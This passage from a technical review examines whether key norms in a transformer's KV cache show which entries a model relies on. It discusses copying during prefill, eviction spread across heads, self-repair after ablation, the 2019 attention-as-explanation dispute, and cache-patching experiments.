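In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) measured what later cache entries hold. Their prompts listed the contents of several boxes ("Box F has the needle"), gave an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and asked what one box now contained. The model processed the whole prompt, but the tokens that produced the answer couldn't attend to the list, only to the instruction, which names no items.

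Three ordinary models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered at most 6% of these questions correctly. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the model read the cache but not what was in it, and accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The entries for the instruction therefore held information about the items, but the original models could hardly use it to answer.

The same kind of test gave a different result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.9% when the tokens that gave the answer couldn't attend to the question, compared with 63.8% when they could. Later cache entries probably contained much of what the model needed from the question, although the model may also have been able to guess some answers without that information.

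Copying makes removed entries look less important than they were, so it can't explain why models in the 2024 study failed without the low-norm entries. But it weakens the conclusion that models can do without the high-norm entries, because they may have already copied information from those entries into others during prefill.

Removing entries before later tokens read them prevents those tokens from copying their information. Devoto and colleagues evicted entries as the text went on in their perplexity test, and keeping low-norm entries still worked well with half the cache removed. Goel and colleagues evict after each block of the prompt, so later blocks cannot attend to the removed entries, though tokens in the same block may already have copied their information. A cleaner test would block attention to the chosen tokens from the start and compare the result with evicting them after prefill.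 The difference would show how much of their information had passed to other tokens during prefill.

Wang and Liu instead built a model, SMem, that encodes each block of text independently. Deleting a block leaves exactly the memory SMem would have had if it had never encoded that block. Its perplexity was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher than that of a comparable transformer, so a model can have this property without predicting text much worse. But results from such a model might not carry over to ordinary transformers, because they work partly by copying information between tokens.

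### Tokens that survive in other heads

Most eviction rules choose which entries to remove separately for each head, so removing an entry rarely removes the token from the whole cache. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, so it stores 256 keys for every token. Removing a random 90% of the entries in each head leaves each token with about 26 keys on average, and the chance that a given token loses all 256 is about two in a trillion.

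If a token with a long key in one head also tends to have long keys in others, selection by norm will remove some tokens from almost every head and leave others nearly intact. Norm-based and random removal would then differ in how they distribute evictions across tokens, as well as in which tokens they pick. A fairer random baseline would record the heads from which the norm rule evicts each token, then randomly shuffle these sets of heads among the tokens. Each head would lose as many entries as under the norm rule, and the number of tokens evicted from all heads would also stay the same.

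*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tracks the Global Eviction Ratio, which is how often the tokens needed for an answer are removed from all heads. In Llama and Qwen models, hallucinations rose sharply when about 90% of the cache was removed, and the ratio jumped at about the same point. This fits the idea that a model can still use a token as long as it remains in at least one head. But both quantities rise as more of the cache is removed, so the correlation alone doesn't show that losing tokens from all heads causes the errors.

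They also found that performance could drop even when the needed tokens stayed in the cache, which they attribute to too many heads keeping the same tokens. A token can therefore be in the cache without the model being able to access it. This matters for the 2024 experiment, which kept every token in the first two layers.

### Compensation by the rest of the network

When researchers disable part of a model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this self-repair using unfinished sentences. For example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name that person. The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". They set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the correct name to zero, then compared the fall in the score with those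 heads' direct contribution to it.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the final score | none (rise of about 0.05) | about 0.38 |

The final score can hide a model's use of its retrieval heads, and in the small model it hides this completely. Much of the difference between the models comes from other heads that lower the score of whichever name is in the lead. When the retrieval heads stop working, the lead shrinks, so these other heads subtract less and offset part of the loss. They normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one.

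Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the model's judgment of whether a statement is true. They moved these neurons step by step from their activation on a true statement to their activation on a false version of it, and measured how 81 later components responded. The response was linear in 68 of them, and 52 of those worked against the signal. These 52 were already opposing the signal before the researchers changed anything, so no backup had to switch on.

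Both studies disabled heads or neurons, not cache entries, but evicting the relevant token from a retrieval head's cache deprives that head of the same content, so a similar response is likely. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) illustrates the problem for eviction scores. Its formula for the effect of removing entries is exact only if the layer's queries, keys and values stay fixed, and it treats the resulting changes in later layers as error.

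Self-repair makes removed entries look less important, so it can hide a model's reliance on an entry but is unlikely to make the model seem to rely on one it doesn't use. Measuring only accuracy hides more of this reliance, because the model gives the same answer even if removal cuts the correct digit's lead from 4 logits to 1. Measuring the lead would reveal the drop, and scaling down an entry's value vector in steps would show whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly.

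Compensation may not greatly change the ranking of entries either. Huang and colleagues predicted the effects of deletions from a formula for one layer and a single estimate of how changes in that layer affect the answer. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with the actual effects, but their Qwen2.5 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Prominence and relevance

Because a key's norm is fixed before the question arrives, a short key might mark the fax number in a hospital leaflet as unusual, but it can't show that a visitor wants it. (If the question came before the leaflet, the keys could reflect it, since each depends on all the preceding text. In the needle and passkey tests, the question comes last.)

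General prominence might still be enough if models need much the same tokens for every question. *G-KV* (2025) compared the tokens that got the most attention from the last group of queries with those that earlier groups had favored. The sets didn't fully match, and they matched less well when a smaller share of tokens was kept. With 55% of the tokens kept for each group, the earlier groups' sets together included nearly 95% of the last group's set. That overlap is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because many such sets combined can include most of the text.

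Bui and colleagues found that many tokens are useful for only part of a reply, while sinks and delimiters remain useful much longer. A score that never changes is better suited to sinks and delimiters. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) kept the full cache until the model had drafted some tokens of its reply, then chose entries with SnapKV's usual scores. This delay alone improved results, and it worked better than the more elaborate selection rules tested in the study.

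To distinguish entries that stand out in general from entries relevant to a particular question, one could keep a document fixed and vary the question. If removing the same entries with small key norms hurts every answer about equally, those entries serve some general function. If each answer depends on different entries, the norm can at best identify entries that might be relevant.

### The dispute over attention weights as explanations

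Researchers had a similar dispute in 2019, when many papers used heatmaps of attention weights to explain a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice mainly on recurrent networks, which process words in sequence. These networks had a single attention step before the output.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, removing the most attended words should change it most. For IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3. Attention also agreed poorly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, with a correlation of 0.37. In a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention step, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing lowers the correlations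 because the network attends to hidden states, and the state at one word may contain information from many others.

They then changed the attention weights in trained models. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. One exception was a network that identified diabetes from hospital records. Shuffling did change its positive predictions, probably because they rested on a few telling words.

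Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter succeeded in training complete models to give the same predictions with different attention, but the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

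They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that had produced them. They gave fixed weights to a small network that saw each word without its neighbors, and measured how well it classified texts (F1 score, where 1 is perfect):

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | IMDb | Movie sentences (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
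| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights therefore contained some real information about which words matter. But on a fourth dataset, about anemia, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that one shouldn't treat it as the only faithful account of how a model reached its prediction.

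*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that altering attention without changing the predictions was harder in models also trained to fill in masked words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reported that attention agrees better with the importance of internal representations than with the importance of the input words.

That last distinction applies to the cache, because an entry belongs to a token's position but can hold content from earlier tokens. An important entry therefore doesn't imply an important word. Key norm is also only a stand-in for attention, which is itself an imperfect guide to importance. Norm can correlate with attention, and attention with importance, without norm correlating with importance. Suppose shorter keys get higher scores, and these scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with attention, while attention has a correlation of 0.4 with importance.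 The correlation between the scores and importance could then be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87.

The choice of task also matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that equal attention weights did almost as well as learned ones on AG News (0.960 against 0.964), so that dataset couldn't show whether attention explains anything. Passkey retrieval may have a similar weakness. If a model could still find the number after losing a random 90% of its cache entries other than the sinks, a perfect score from keeping low-norm entries would be little evidence about norms.

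Removal experiments have an advantage over the heatmaps because they change the model's computation and measure the result, much like the leave-one-out test that attention weights failed. The 2019 objections therefore count more against the correlation between norm and attention than against the removal results.

### Matched removals and patching

A better removal test would keep the sinks in every condition and match the entries it compares. It could pair each short-key entry with a nearby long-key entry from the same head and the same type of token, such as two digits in neighboring sentences, and remove one or the other. Any remaining difference between the effects of the two removals couldn't come from punctuation, position or lost sinks. *DecodeShare* (2026) uses matched controls of equal size for its interventions during generation, and warns that results from replacing activations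 can depend on the metric and details of the method.

Replacing cache entries with those from another prompt, known as patching, can show which information a model takes from them, whereas deleting them shows only that the model gets worse. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied models that compute while processing a row of meaningless dots. It copied the cached entries for 100 dots from one problem into another problem that differed in a hidden number. The answer changed in 34.7% of 409 pairs, but in only 6.4% did it become the answer to the problem the entries came from. The dots clearly mattered, but most changes only corrupted the answer, as deletion might have done.

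*SCIT* (2026) reported a much clearer result for models that reason in hidden states instead of words. When the researchers replaced only the cache entries, one model gave the answer implied by the new entries in 97.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for entries from a random example. A second model did so in 63.6% of cases, and in 99.2% when they also replaced its current hidden state. The cache therefore held most, but not all, of what the second model used.

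Patching also works between models. Across 12 tasks, *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) exchanged caches between ordinary models and versions fine-tuned to behave differently. A fine-tuned model's cache could transfer the new behavior to the original model, and the original model's cache could remove that behavior from the fine-tuned model.

A cache entry can be critical to an answer without containing it, so a successful patch doesn't show that the answer is stored in the patched entries. Wu and Shomali gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt in which b = 18 and c = 20, followed by a = b + 1, and asked for a. They replaced the cached entries for the last assignment with those from a prompt that read a = c + 1. In tests of this kind, the answer followed the new assignment (here, 21) 64% of the time, but it never did when they hid the line c = 20. The patched entries determined which variable the model looked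 up, and the number came from that variable's own line.

Patching could directly test key norm as a sign of what the model uses. The test would use two passkey prompts that differ only in the number, say 48213 and 31764, and copy cache entries from the second into the first. One run would copy only the entries with the shortest keys. Another would copy the same number of entries with long keys, matched to the first set by token type and position. The opening marker has the same entry in both prompts, so the main sink would not change. If the model answered 31764 only after receiving the short-key entries, those entries would carry information it uses to find or state the number. Hiding the original digits would show whether the information helps the model find the number or state it.
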